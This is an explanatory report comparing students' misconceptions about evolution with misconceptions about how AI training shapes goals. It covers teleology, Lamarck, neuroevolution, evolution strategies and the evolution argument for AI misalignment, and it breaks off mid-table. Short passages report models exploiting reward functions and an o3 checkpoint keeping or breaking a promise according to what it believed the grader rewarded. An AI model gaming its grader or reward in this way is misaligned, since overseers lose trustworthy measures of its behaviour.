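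*Acceptance and knowledge of evolutionary theory among third-year university students in Spain* reports that 981 students scored an average of 5.4 out of 10 on general knowledge of evolution, although acceptance of evolution was 87.2%. Biology students did best, scoring 6.5 according to Archila and colleagues. Disbelief in evolution therefore cannot account for most of the misunderstanding, at least in Spain. *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students* (Salazar-Enriquez, Guzman-Sepulveda and Peñaloza, 2023) reports an average of 4.5 out of 10 among 370 students in Mexico.

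Disbelief can still distort a test, because a student who knows what biologists think may mark a statement false for religious reasons. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* tested students at a religious university in the United States and added the words "According to science…" to its questions to try to reduce this problem.

### When a purpose is a sound explanation

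Many of these studies count teleological answers as errors. Kampourakis, who had done so himself, argues that this is too simple. "In order to pump blood" is a teleological answer to the question of why we have hearts, but it can be scientifically correct, depending on how the speaker thinks the heart's existence is connected to what it does.

The beetles' colour shows the difference. Each of the following explanations could lead someone to say that the beetles are brown in order to hide from birds.

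| Kind of explanation | Why the beetles are brown |
|---|---|
| Design teleology, outside agent | God or Nature turned them brown so that they could hide |
| Design teleology, need | They turned from green to brown because they needed to hide |
| Selection teleology | Brown beetles hid better than green ones, so more of them survived and had brown offspring |

In design teleology, a trait exists because someone intended it or because the organism needed it. Kampourakis counts explanations by need as design because they treat an organism's parts as though they had been made to meet its requirements, even if the speaker does not believe in a designer. In selection teleology, a trait exists because its past effects led to its being kept. He sets out the reasoning in steps:

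1. Brown colour is present in the population.
2. It conceals the beetles that have it.
3. Concealment is an advantage, because concealed beetles avoid predators.
4. Selection therefore favours brown colour.
5. Concealment is therefore a cause of the presence of brown colour.

Earlier beetles survived because their colour hid them, and this is why later beetles are brown. Because two different generations are involved, the effect doesn't come before its cause, although it may look that way. The explanation also requires that beetles inherit their colour and that there were beetles of another colour to compete with. It would fail for the thumping noise of hearts, since there was no selection for the noise.

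Design and selection also lead to different expectations. A designer who gave organisms whatever they needed would have given whales gills, as sharks have. Kampourakis describes a documentary in which two orcas separated a newborn grey whale from its mother and pushed it under until it drowned, which could not have happened if it had gills. Selection can only work with the variants that arise, and whales have lungs because they descend from land animals that had them.

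Some philosophers reject even selection teleology. Robert Cummins argued that traits do not evolve because of their functions, since competing variants usually have the same function. For example, wolves' legs are for running whether they are long or short, so running cannot explain why long legs spread. This objection is stronger against the claim that wolves have long legs in order to run than against the claim that long legs spread because wolves with them ran faster and caught more prey. Kampourakis accepts that some useful traits were never selected for their present use and that selection does not explain everything in evolution. He recommends teaching selection teleology mainly because students otherwise tend to assume design, and notes that researchers still need to test whether students can learn the difference between selection and design.

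If he is right, the phrase "in order to" is not enough to identify an error. A researcher who hears that eagles have wings in order to fly has to ask how the wings came to exist. The statement that individuals change in order to adapt is easier to classify. Archila and colleagues treat it as design teleology based on need, because in it the organisms themselves change to meet a need.

### What Lamarck believed

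Researchers often call answers that explain traits by need, effort or use "Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The label is convenient but historically misleading. Lamarck developed the idea that using an organ strengthens it and disuse weakens it. In his account, a changed environment gave animals new needs, which led to new habits, and these habits altered their bodies over many generations. Students who think that a need produces a trait directly leave out the habits, which were central to Lamarck's theory.

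Lamarck also did not invent the belief that offspring inherit acquired traits. Gregory points out that thinkers had assumed this for some 2,000 years, and that people wrongly attribute to Lamarck the idea that organisms evolve by consciously wanting to change. In this report, "Lamarckian error" is the modern label, and covers beliefs about need and effort that Lamarck would not have recognised as his theory.

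How often researchers find Lamarckian explanations also depends on how they define "Lamarckian". In *The Interpretation of Students' Lamarckian Explanations*, Boersma and Geraedts recall that in an earlier study they counted an answer as Lamarckian only if it said that individuals adapted during their lives and passed the changes on. They found hardly any such answers among their Dutch students. Other studies use looser criteria or do not state them, so an answer such as "the animal adapted" may count as Lamarckian in one study and as unclear in another.

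"Lamarckian" ideas may even be useful to students. For *Biological “Misconceptions” are Productive for Students’ Sensemaking*, Svoboda, Bejamin and colleagues interviewed 13 students, six of whom used such ideas. They concluded that the ideas helped these students reason about questions and propose mechanisms. A sample of six can only suggest this, and a false idea can still help someone start reasoning.

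### Do students mean what they say?

Biologists also say that a trait evolved "for" something, but they mean it as shorthand. Studies disagree about whether students do too. Jungwirth concluded that most students took anthropomorphic descriptions literally. Gregory contrasts two later studies. Tamir and Zohar interviewed 28 Israeli pupils in 1991 and suggested that older pupils can tell a convenient teleological description from a real explanation. Moore and colleagues tested 126 first-year university students in South Africa in 2002 and concluded that students do not distinguish specialists' figurative language from literal statements about genetics.

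Tamir and Zohar's figures give some support to both sides.

| | Grade 10 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted teleological descriptions | 88% | 75% |
| Gave wholly teleological explanations | 38% | 16% |
| Gave partly teleological explanations | 56% | 67% |
| Believed that animals wish, try or strive | 81% | 42% |
| Believed that plants wish, try or strive | 25% | 33% |

Far more pupils accepted teleological descriptions than gave entirely teleological explanations of traits, so accepting such a description is poor evidence of a firm belief. But most of the older pupils gave at least partly teleological explanations, and a third thought that plants strive. The differences between the grades are uncertain because there were so few pupils.

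Even a sincere answer may not reflect a settled belief. Boersma and Geraedts reviewed 12 studies to find out whether students hold a stable Lamarckian theory or put together an explanation when asked a particular question. Many of the studies reported only group percentages, which cannot show whether the same students gave the same kind of answer each time. None showed that individual students remained consistently Lamarckian over time. In one study, 28 of 35 primary-school children explained things consistently, but only three of them were consistently Lamarckian.

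Boersma and Geraedts concluded that explanations made up on the spot could account for all the evidence. However, they had decided in advance that occasional consistency would also count in favour of this view, which makes the view hard to refute. Critics of their earlier study replied that many studies document Lamarckian misconceptions. Those studies show that such answers are common, which Boersma and Geraedts do not deny, but they provide less evidence of how stable the answers are. The wording of a question certainly affects the answers. When Kampourakis and Zogza varied the amount of information in their questions to 98 Greek ninth-graders, the share who answered in terms of natural selection ranged from 2% to 40%.

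The most surprising result is that younger children rarely gave teleological answers. In *Following Darwin's footsteps*, Sá‐Pinto, Pinto and colleagues (2021) tested fourth-graders aged 9 to 10 at two schools in northern Portugal, before and after 44 of them took a set of lessons. The children read about butterflies with long or short feeding tubes, of which the more common kind could feed from fewer flowers. They then predicted what the population would look like in 100 years and explained why. Fewer than 2% of their answers were teleological.

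The children made other mistakes. Before the lessons, 63% of one class and 35% of the other predicted that the more common butterflies would stay more common. Many argued that the larger group would have more offspring, which overlooked the food supply but did not appeal to need or effort.

Sá-Pinto and colleagues suggest that people may pick up teleological habits later, from teachers, books and the media. They also cite a study in which young children gave teleological explanations before instruction, and say the reasons for the difference are unclear. The question itself may be one reason. The children learned from it that both kinds of butterfly already existed and that offspring inherited the difference, so they did not have to explain where a new trait came from, which is where people most often appeal to need. Giving the same question to teenagers and adults would help show whether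 the low figure was due to the children's age or the test.

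## Is gradient-based training more like Darwin's process or Lamarck's?

During training, a network's weights change in a useful direction, and the changes persist. Some students wrongly think that beetles likewise change in the direction they need and then pass the change on. The belief that a network strives during training is therefore closer to the truth than students' Lamarckian errors about organisms, although it is still false.

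### Two ways to reduce an error

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². The error is lowest when *w* is 3, but training starts at *w* = 0, where the error is 9. Gradient descent takes its first steps as follows.

1. The training program calculates the slope of the error, 2(*w* − 3), which is −6 at *w* = 0. The minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the error.
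2. It multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from *w*, which moves *w* to 0.6.
3. The error is now 5.76. The next step starts from 0.6, where the slope is −4.8, and moves *w* to 1.08.

A mutate-and-select program does without the slope. It makes several copies of the network, changes the weight of each copy at random, measures the errors and keeps the best copy. Suppose it draws these four changes:

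| Random change | New *w* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 14.44 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 9.61 |
| +0.3 | 0.3 | 7.29 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 |

The program keeps the copy with *w* = 0.5 and discards the rest. The result is close to gradient descent's, but it took four trials, two of which made the error worse. If all four changes had been negative, it would have been best to keep the original network and try again.

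Calculating the direction doesn't guarantee an improvement. With a step size of 1.1, gradient descent would move *w* to 6.6 and raise the error to 12.96, because the slope at 0 only describes how the error changes near 0. A mutate-and-select program that always keeps the original as a candidate can't raise the error.

The table compares both programs with natural selection and with what Lamarck believed.

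| | Gradient descent | Mutate and select | Natural selection | Lamarck's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gives a change its direction? | The calculated slope | Nothing, as changes are random | Nothing, as mutations are undirected | Habits that animals form to meet their needs |
| What changes over time? | One network | One network, by way of many copies | The mix of traits in a population | Each animal and its descendants |
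| Do acquired changes last? | Yes | Yes, in the copy that the program keeps | No, offspring do not inherit them | Yes |

The last row makes a large difference. If an animal inherits a value of 0 and learns its way to 0.6 during its life, its offspring still start from 0, apart from any mutation. When gradient descent has moved a value from 0 to 0.6, it starts its next step from 0.6.

### Why the striving belief still fails

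Lamarck's idea of directed, lasting change is thus wrong for organisms but roughly right for a model's weights. It is only roughly right because each update follows the slope towards lower error on the current batch of examples, which may raise the error on others, and because later training can overwrite what earlier training produced.

In Lamarck's account, however, an animal's own habits alter its body. Running a network does not alter its weights. A separate program calculates the slope and changes them, and in the example above it changed a single number, which can't need or try anything. Suppose a programmer mistakenly types a plus sign where the update should have a minus. The same weight now moves to −0.6, and the error rises to 12.96. If the weight changed because the network needed a lower error, the typo would have made no difference.

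The word "learning" may encourage the belief that a model improves by striving, because people improve at a skill while they use it. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out that deep learning separates training from use, while human learning doesn't seem to. He thinks evolution is the better comparison, and it at least doesn't suggest that a model practises.

A model's own behaviour does affect its training when it is trained on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model reasons at unusual length about a hard problem and solves it. The update makes long reasoning more likely, so the behaviour has left a lasting change, much as Lamarck thought habits did. But the change depends on the answer's score, and a wrong answer could have made long reasoning less likely.

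A future system might also choose its own training data. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes a hypothetical AI that tries to improve its bioengineering by rapidly gathering and analysing new biological data. If such a system were trying to improve in the behavioural sense, the striving belief would correctly explain why it collected the data, but the gradient would still determine how the data changed its weights.

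### When random mutations add up to a gradient

Under some conditions, undirected mutation can produce the same result as changes in a calculated direction. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved this for a simple kind of neuroevolution, the training of a network by mutating its weights. The procedure repeats three steps.

1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ.
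2. Measure the error again.
3. Keep the mutation if the error has not risen. If it has risen, keep the mutation with probability e^(−β × rise in error), and otherwise restore the old weights.

The constant β sets how strict the third step is. For very small mutations, the average change in the weights per trial is

−(βσ² / 2) × gradient

where the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. If β is infinite, the program rejects every mutation that raises the error, and the average change becomes σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the direction in which the error falls fastest.

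In the strict version with one weight, mutations at *w* = 0 are as likely to lower *w* as to raise it, but the program rejects those that lower it, so the direction of change comes from selection. With σ = 0.01, *w* rises by an average of 0.004 per trial, counting rejected trials. At that rate, about 150 trials cover the distance that gradient descent covered in its first step.

The same formula shows that a smaller share of each mutation is useful in a larger network. A random change to *N* weights has a typical length of σ√*N*, but the average progress remains 0.4σ. In a network with 7,489 weights, that is less than half a percent of the mutation's typical length.

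Whitelam and colleagues tested their result by training networks of that size and smaller to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights, the weights averaged over 1,000 separate runs closely followed those from gradient descent, apart from some discrepancy in the largest ones. For the network with 7,489 weights, the average over 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. Single runs scattered around the average, and in a less strict version they looked little like gradient descent.

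The proof assumes that the mutations are small and that the error is a fixed function of the weights, which is not quite true when each step uses a different random batch of examples. Gradient descent matches the average of many independent runs from the same starting point. Each run mutates a single network, so the match does not require a population. More elaborate methods, in which networks exchange information or change their structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

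The result shows that calculating a direction for each change matters less than it seems to, but it doesn't determine which goals training produces. If two procedures lead to the same weights, they lead to the same goal, whatever it is. In CoinRun, for example, the theorem gives no reason to expect a policy that goes to the coin rather than one that goes right. Developers also use the network from a single run, not the average of a thousand, so two runs of neuroevolution could end with different goals. The theorem is also about direct mutations to weights, whereas mutations in animals affect genes, which only influence how a brain develops and learns.

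In practice, the choice of procedure can affect how a model behaves. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using a method related to mutation and selection. The program makes 30 variants of a model by adding random noise to all its weights, and scores them. It then moves the original model by a weighted average of the 30 sets of noise, rather than simply keeping the best variant. In this average, noise from variants with above-average scores counts positively, and noise from those with below-average scores counts negatively.

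On the one-weight problem, two variants are enough to show why this works. Changing the weight by +0.5 gives an error of 6.25, and changing it by −0.5 gives an error of 12.25. The error falls by 6 as the weight rises by 1, which gives the slope of −6 without calculus.

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights solved 10% of the puzzles before training, 32.5% after the best of the reinforcement learning runs, and 60.5% after training with evolution strategies. The gap was smaller for the smallest Llama model, which solved 14.5% with reinforcement learning and 16.8% with evolution strategies.

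Qiu and colleagues also trained models to give concise answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward function unless the researchers added a penalty, while models trained with evolution strategies did not exploit it even without one. Their explanation is that evolution strategies raise the average score of many nearby networks, which is harder to do with a fragile trick than raising the score of one network. The difference is compatible with the theorem, because their noise has a definite size and because reinforcement learning varies a model's replies, not its weights. But anyone who argues about "selection" in general may overlook differences that matter for specification gaming.

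### Breeding dogs that sit

Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* replaces the picture of a dog that sits to get a biscuit with an example of selective breeding. Someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the others. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command, although none has received a biscuit. Ringer concludes that people should think of reinforcement learning as selection, not as an incentive.

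Thinking of training as selection helped him explain the CoinRun result. He had first supposed that the agent wanted the coin during training and then, when the coin moved, wanted to go right. Now he no longer had to assume that its goal had changed, because the agent could have been going right all along.

A reader objected that the story of breeding dogs to sit describes a genetic algorithm, a program that mutates candidates, selects the best and combines them. A breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas gradient descent requires calculating how each weight affects the result. The reader suggested a different story, in which a trainer asks one dog to sit, records its brain activity, alters its brain in a way that should make sitting more likely, erases its memory and asks again.

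The objection is correct about weights, but breeding describes reasonably well how a model's replies change. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, the attempts vary before anyone scores them, and the scores then determine which kinds of reply become more common. The dogs in the story therefore best correspond to replies from a single network. The match is imperfect because a partly trained network already tends to produce the kinds of reply that have scored well, so its new attempts are not random in the way that mutations are.

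Breeding does not support another of Ringer's conclusions, that because the model doesn't see the reward, a learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more of it. A breeder who keeps the dogs that sit might end up with dogs eager to please whoever is judging them. The late o3 checkpoint, which broke or kept its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded, is more like those dogs than like dogs that simply sit.

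*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* defends the breeding analogy for a different reason. Breeders choose both the conditions in which animals live and the behaviour that counts as success, just as developers choose the training data and the reward. The essay presents dogs as fairly reassuring because they have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they respond strongly to human faces. But it also casts doubt on whether a superintelligent dog would be safe, because the dog might replace people with owners who were better at playing with dogs. According to the essay, the analogy is also imperfect because breeders have to wait for useful variants to turn up, while gradient descent adjusts every weight using purpose-made examples.

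### The argument from human evolution

The best-known comparison between training and evolution is about human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would cause human extinction, use it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument concerns genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and through relatives who carry the same genes.

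1. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers had high genetic fitness.
2. Early humans knew nothing about genes. They had desires, such as those for sweet food and sex, which led to high fitness in the conditions of the time.
3. People now understand genetic fitness, but most of them have not adopted it as their aim. They use contraception.
4. Training likewise favours whatever scores well, so an AI system will acquire desires that accompanied high scores and will not pursue the training objective itself.
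5. When the system becomes able to satisfy those desires in new ways, the results will depart from what its designers wanted.

The example is common outside this debate too. Hanada uses it in his lecture notes to explain why a model that plans may have a different objective from the one it was trained on. He adds that a taste for sweetness once helped people find scarce nutrition but now makes them overweight.

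People can use the first three steps to refute the selected-goal belief, since a single case in which selection did not produce the matching goal disproves the claim that it always does. If they go on to the last two steps and make a forecast about AI, the forecast also requires that training resemble human evolution in whatever made people's goals diverge from fitness.

#### Do people pursue genetic fitness after all?

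Most people want children, but in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection made people want things that usually go with genetic fitness, not fitness itself. They point out that sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, although someone who wanted to spread their genes would gladly pay the bank, and that few tyrants have tried to use their power to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that many parents would be delighted, and conclude that parents care about their children and not about the DNA.

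*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the last example. Natural selection favours inherited traits, and DNA is the material that carries them. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its genome would have more DNA but no more descendants. By this standard, parents who want children like themselves want something close to what selection favoured. This is a good objection to the imaginary treatment, provided that the treated children could still pass on their traits. It doesn't apply to sperm banks, because a man who donated as often as possible would spread his traits as well as his DNA, and hardly anyone wants to do that.

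*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that outcomes matter more than motives, and that human intelligence has enormously increased the number of humans. That increase has held so far, and it counts against the claim that goals other than fitness must soon lead to disaster for fitness. But people can spread their genes without aiming to, so the size of the human population does not support the belief that selection gives organisms the goal they were selected for.

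#### Was there a single thing to pursue?

Kaj Sotala doubts that evolution selected humans for one constant thing. In England, birds ate the more visible peppered moths, so selection favoured light moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then light ones again when the air became cleaner. Biologists can describe all three periods as selection for higher fitness, but Sotala regards fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not as a separate target.

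On this view, evolution gave people a mixture of desires, for sex, children, company, art and much else, and people still have them. He also argues that contraception is a weaker example than it seems. Some foraging societies limited their families by infanticide or neglect, so the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. People also had to want to raise them. He would expect goals to hold up better than the argument suggests if training rewarded one thing consistently, as when developers train a network to classify pictures.

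A reader who broadly defended the argument replied that it only needs old desires to be able to produce very new behaviour. Curiosity and a fear of death are ancient, for example, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala accepted this weaker version but objected to the stronger claim that evolution shows AI will depart catastrophically from its training by default.

His point about fitness does not support the selected-goal belief either. The behaviour that earns reward can also differ greatly between training tasks. If we should not expect people to pursue fitness, because selection acted on particular traits, then for the same reason we should not expect a model to pursue reward.

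#### One process or two?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) compares how evolution and AI training work to argue against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities after which its good behaviour breaks down. He argues that human evolution involved two processes. Natural selection slowly changed the genes that influence how brains learn, and each brain then did its own learning, most of which was lost when the person died. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one.

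In his view, human abilities grew so quickly because culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would accumulate information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes did. AI developers have no similar untapped source of rapid progress, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large network directly, and that network keeps what it has learned.

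Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than like one model before and after deployment. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, they tested the same trained weights in a new situation. But a person born today learns from modern rewards and experiences from the start, rather than growing up in the ancestral environment and then encountering contraception.

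This is the most damaging reply to the forecast, because it removes the supposed parallel between contraception and a model that misbehaves in a new situation. How strong the reply is depends on how much of what people want comes from learning. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes says he thinks evolution mostly designed a learning procedure, including the brain's own reward signals. But he notes that other researchers, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If genes fix most human desires, then those desires stayed the same when the environment changed, which partly restores the parallel with CoinRun.

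Byrnes nevertheless calls evolution a "perfectly fine example" of the general point that training on a reward need not produce a model whose goal is to maximise that reward. Pope's account is consistent with this, because selection did not produce people who pursue genetic fitness, whether it acted on their desires directly or through a learning procedure.

#### What the differences predict

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and gradient descent differ. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they point out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information and has to produce a whole brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network. They advise care with biological analogies.

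But they think this difference is a reason for more worry. Genes could not hold a complete guide to lying, so a simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them real friends. A network can hold a great many conversational patterns, and it can learn to imitate friendliness without being friendly. The essay on selective breeding draws the opposite conclusion. A genome cannot represent an idea such as "what humans would want from a companion", so selection could never make that idea an animal's goal. A language model can represent it, and further training can connect it to the model's behaviour, although the essay says this is harder to do reliably in every situation.

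Both conclusions start from the same fact about gradient descent, and researchers can determine which is right through experiments on models but not from the history of human evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the evolution-based forecast to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars when battlefield reports are available. Twenty years ago, broad analogies may have been the best evidence about trained AI systems, but researchers can now test how particular models behave outside their training.

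The same essay accepts that evolution shows a selection process can produce goals that differ from its criterion. The CoinRun agent showed this for gradient-based training, without relying on disputed claims about genes or contraception. The experiment also measured how much varying the coin's position in training helped, while the argument from evolution gives no such figure. It uses one species, shaped by a different process, as a guide to how often and how far a model's goals will depart from its training objective.

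## Are the errors about training and about evolution the same errors?

People might misunderstand evolution and AI training in the same way, even if human evolution is a poor guide to what training produces. A student might think that beetles turned brown because they needed to hide, and a user might think that a chatbot improved because it was trying to be helpful. If these are the same error, decades of research on teaching evolution could help people who explain AI training, but if they only look alike, some of the remedies from that research may not carry over.

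### Comparing the errors

The table pairs each belief about training with the most similar error about evolution. In a close match, people make the same faulty inference in both cases. In a partial match, the inferences are similar, but the conclusion is closer to the truth for models than for organisms.

| Belief about training | Nearest error about evolution | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
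| Selected-goal: a model pursues whatever training selected for or its designers intended | Design teleology: a trait exists because someone intended it or the organism needed it | Close | Both go straight from a purpose to a property of the result, and leave out how the result came about |
| Reward-wanting: a model trained with reward wants reward | Organisms want to survive or reproduce because selection favours those that do | Partial | Both turn a measure of success into a desire, but some models do come to seek reward |
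| Striving: a model changes because it needs or tries to improve | Lamarckian error: organisms acquire traits through need, use or effort and pass them on | Partial | Both explain change by need or effort, but a network's weights do change in a useful direction and keep the change |
| No counterpart | The whole species changes together | None | A single network does change as a whole |
| Reward-as-message: a learner reads reward as a statement of what the teacher intends | No counterpart | None | Natural selection has no teacher whose intentions an organism could read |

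Even the close match is imperfect, because models have designers and organisms do not. Stern, Delaval and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implicit associations of teleology and essentialism concepts with genetics concepts* that it is legitimate to explain an artefact's features by the purpose they were designed for. Aeroplanes have wings in order to fly, because engineers gave them wings for that purpose. Similarly, it can be correct to say that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests because its developers wanted it to. The mistake is to conclude that the chatbot itself must have the developers' aim, since an aeroplane does not aim to fly even though it was designed to.

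*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) distinguishes three ways of seeing purpose that help separate these beliefs. In the design stance, people see something as having a function but no goals of its own, like a knife or a heart. In the basic-goal stance, they see an agent that pursues fixed goals without reflecting on them, like a predator. In the belief stance, they see an agent that can think about its goals and be wrong about the world.

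A person with the selected-goal belief moves from the design stance to the basic-goal stance by treating a model's purpose as the model's own goal. The reward-as-message belief requires the belief stance, because the learner has to form a view of what its teacher intends. Some students attribute wishes to animals and even plants, but that is different from thinking that an animal works out what natural selection wants from it.

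Picturing a varied population as one thing is an error about evolution with no counterpart in training, because a network is one thing. Shtulman found that people who make this error cite need as a cause of change much more often than others do, so this error may be one cause of the Lamarckian error. The belief that a network changes by striving would need another source.

### A preference for purposes

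One possible shared cause is a general preference for explaining things by their purpose. Kelemen (1999) proposed in *Function, goals and intention* that children understand intentional behaviour and artefacts especially well, and that this makes them prone to "promiscuous teleology", the habit of seeing all kinds of natural objects as existing for a purpose. Adults are more selective, but experiments with time limits suggest that they keep the habit.

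Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, asked adults to judge explanations at a fast pace, at a moderate pace or without a time limit. People who had to hurry accepted more unwarranted explanations based on purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Time pressure had not simply made them careless, because they made no more mistakes than the others on control statements, which included false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes".

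Kelemen, Rottman and Seston then tested people who reject such explanations professionally, physical scientists from top-ranked American universities, in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations overall than undergraduates and members of the public of the same age. But they too accepted more of them under time pressure, while their accuracy on the control statements stayed high. In a second study, the scientists did no better than humanities scholars. Long education seems to weaken the preference, but specialising in science doesn't seem to weaken it further.

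People with Alzheimer's disease accept unwarranted explanations based on purpose even without time pressure. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports an earlier study in which patients were more likely than healthy people of similar age to agree that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, and to prefer such an answer to a physical explanation. This fits the idea that healthy adults suppress a preference for explanations based on purpose.

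Such a preference could produce several of the beliefs about training. Someone who looks for a purpose in everything will readily suppose that a network changes in order to improve, or that it produces high-scoring answers in order to score highly. *Means to an end*, a study of moral reasoning, also found more purpose-based errors under time pressure. It suggests, more specifically, that people assume by default that outcomes are intended. This assumption would lead directly to the selected-goal belief, since a high score is the most conspicuous outcome of training. It explains the reward-as-message belief less well, because that belief concerns what a learner understands.

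#### Do the answers show a bias?

Critics doubt that accepting a purpose-based answer reveals a deep assumption about nature. Joo, Yousif and Keil, in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, point out that "why" can mean either "how did this come about?" or "what is this for?" Someone who hears the second question will naturally prefer an answer that gives a purpose. In *Understanding “Why”* (2022), the same researchers use this ambiguity to explain why people endorse such answers.

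In *Undergraduate students' perception of cardiorespiratory physiology during exercise*, Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) asked 297 students to complete nine sentences by choosing between a purpose and a mechanism. For example, students could say that heart rate increases during exercise because active tissues need oxygen-rich blood (the purpose) or because the nerve signals to the heart change (the mechanism). Students who had taken physiology courses still chose the purpose 59% of the time, compared with 72% for students on related degrees who had not yet taken one.

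This result may overstate the students' preference for purpose-based explanations, because the researchers had told them that there was no wrong answer. In a pilot study with 32 other students, a lecture on the difference between the two kinds of explanation reduced the share of purpose-based answers to 17%. The lecture may have changed how these students think about the body. They may equally have learned from it which kind of answer the researchers had in mind, in which case many of the earlier answers reflected how students interpreted the question, not how they think about the body.

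ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, in *Teleological reasoning about nature*, raise another possibility, that such answers express relationships in nature and not a belief in intentional design. Someone who agrees that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life may be thinking of how living things depend on the sun.

These objections are strongest against studies that count any purpose-based answer as an error. They explain less well why people give more such answers under time pressure, although people in a hurry might also read "because" more loosely. Evidence for the preference is weaker still when people are given the relevant facts. The Portuguese fourth-graders who learned from the question that both kinds of butterfly already existed rarely appealed to purpose.

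### Processes without a director

The psychologist Michelene Chi argues that many persistent misconceptions arise because people sort processes into broad kinds and put some in the wrong one. Her explanation doesn't rely on a preference for explaining things by their purpose. In a directed process, such as building a wall, someone with a plan brings about the overall result. In what Chi calls an emergent process, the overall pattern arises from many separate events, none of which aims at it. For example, a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water even though each molecule moves at random.

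Natural selection is emergent in this sense, because nothing guides the beetle population as it becomes browner. A student who thinks this process is directed will look for what directs it, and may decide it is the beetles, their needs, or nature. Chi's account also covers the idea that a whole species changes together, which need not involve a purpose.

In 1998 Ferrari and Chi tested 40 American university students who were not studying biology. According to Gregory, 37% of the students' answers contained at least some Darwinian elements, but their overall understanding was poor. The students may have learned the separate ideas without seeing what kind of process they add up to, or they may have learned the ideas badly.

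Chi's account fits training less well than it fits evolution, because developers direct training through their choice of loss or reward. It is correct to call training a directed process, and the mistake is to think the network does the directing. Chi's distinction may apply better to how a trained network works. A network that steers towards a coin or a wall does so through a great many weights, none of which has a goal. But misunderstanding how goals arise from weights is a different error from misunderstanding which goal they produce.

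### Misleading words

The vocabulary may cause some of these errors. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then credited the programs with understanding or goals. He suggested that they use a meaningless label such as "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something.

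"Reward" is easy to test in this way. In the example with two actions, the reward was a number that multiplied the change to the logits. If textbooks had called it the "update multiplier", few readers would conclude, without being given a reason, that a network wants a large one. "Selected for" has a similar problem. In everyday English, a player selected for a team was chosen by someone with an aim, but in Sober's usage the phrase only identifies a cause.

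The word "fitness" has caused the same trouble in evolutionary biology. There it refers to reproductive output, so a weak animal with many offspring is fitter than a strong one with few. Several studies in Gregory's review found students who thought it meant physical condition, and fewer than a third of the 1,228 trainee teachers in a German survey understood the term. Gregory also criticises "survival of the fittest", a phrase Darwin borrowed from the economist Herbert Spencer in 1869. It draws attention to survival, which matters in evolution only insofar as it affects reproduction.

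McDermott gave an argument but no experiment, and confusion about "fitness" shows only that one technical term misleads people. Vocabulary can't fully explain the errors about evolution either. Students' favourite explanation is "need", which is not a term they pick up from evolutionary theory. According to Gregory, many of these misconceptions develop early in childhood, before anyone has taught the children biology.

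Vocabulary could matter more for errors about training, because nobody grows up with intuitions about policy gradients and most people learn about the process through words such as "learning", "reward" and "goal". But a word can mislead people only if it calls up a concept they already have. "Reward" suggests wanting because people know what it is like to want a reward, so the vocabulary may trigger the same habits of explanation that Kelemen studied.

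### Old intuitions under new knowledge

If these beliefs come from early intuitions, learning the correct account may not remove them. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, investigated what happens to people's original theories after they learn scientific ones. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could while staying accurate. The statements covered ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, and came in sets of four like this one.

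| | Scientifically true | Scientifically false |
|---|---|---|
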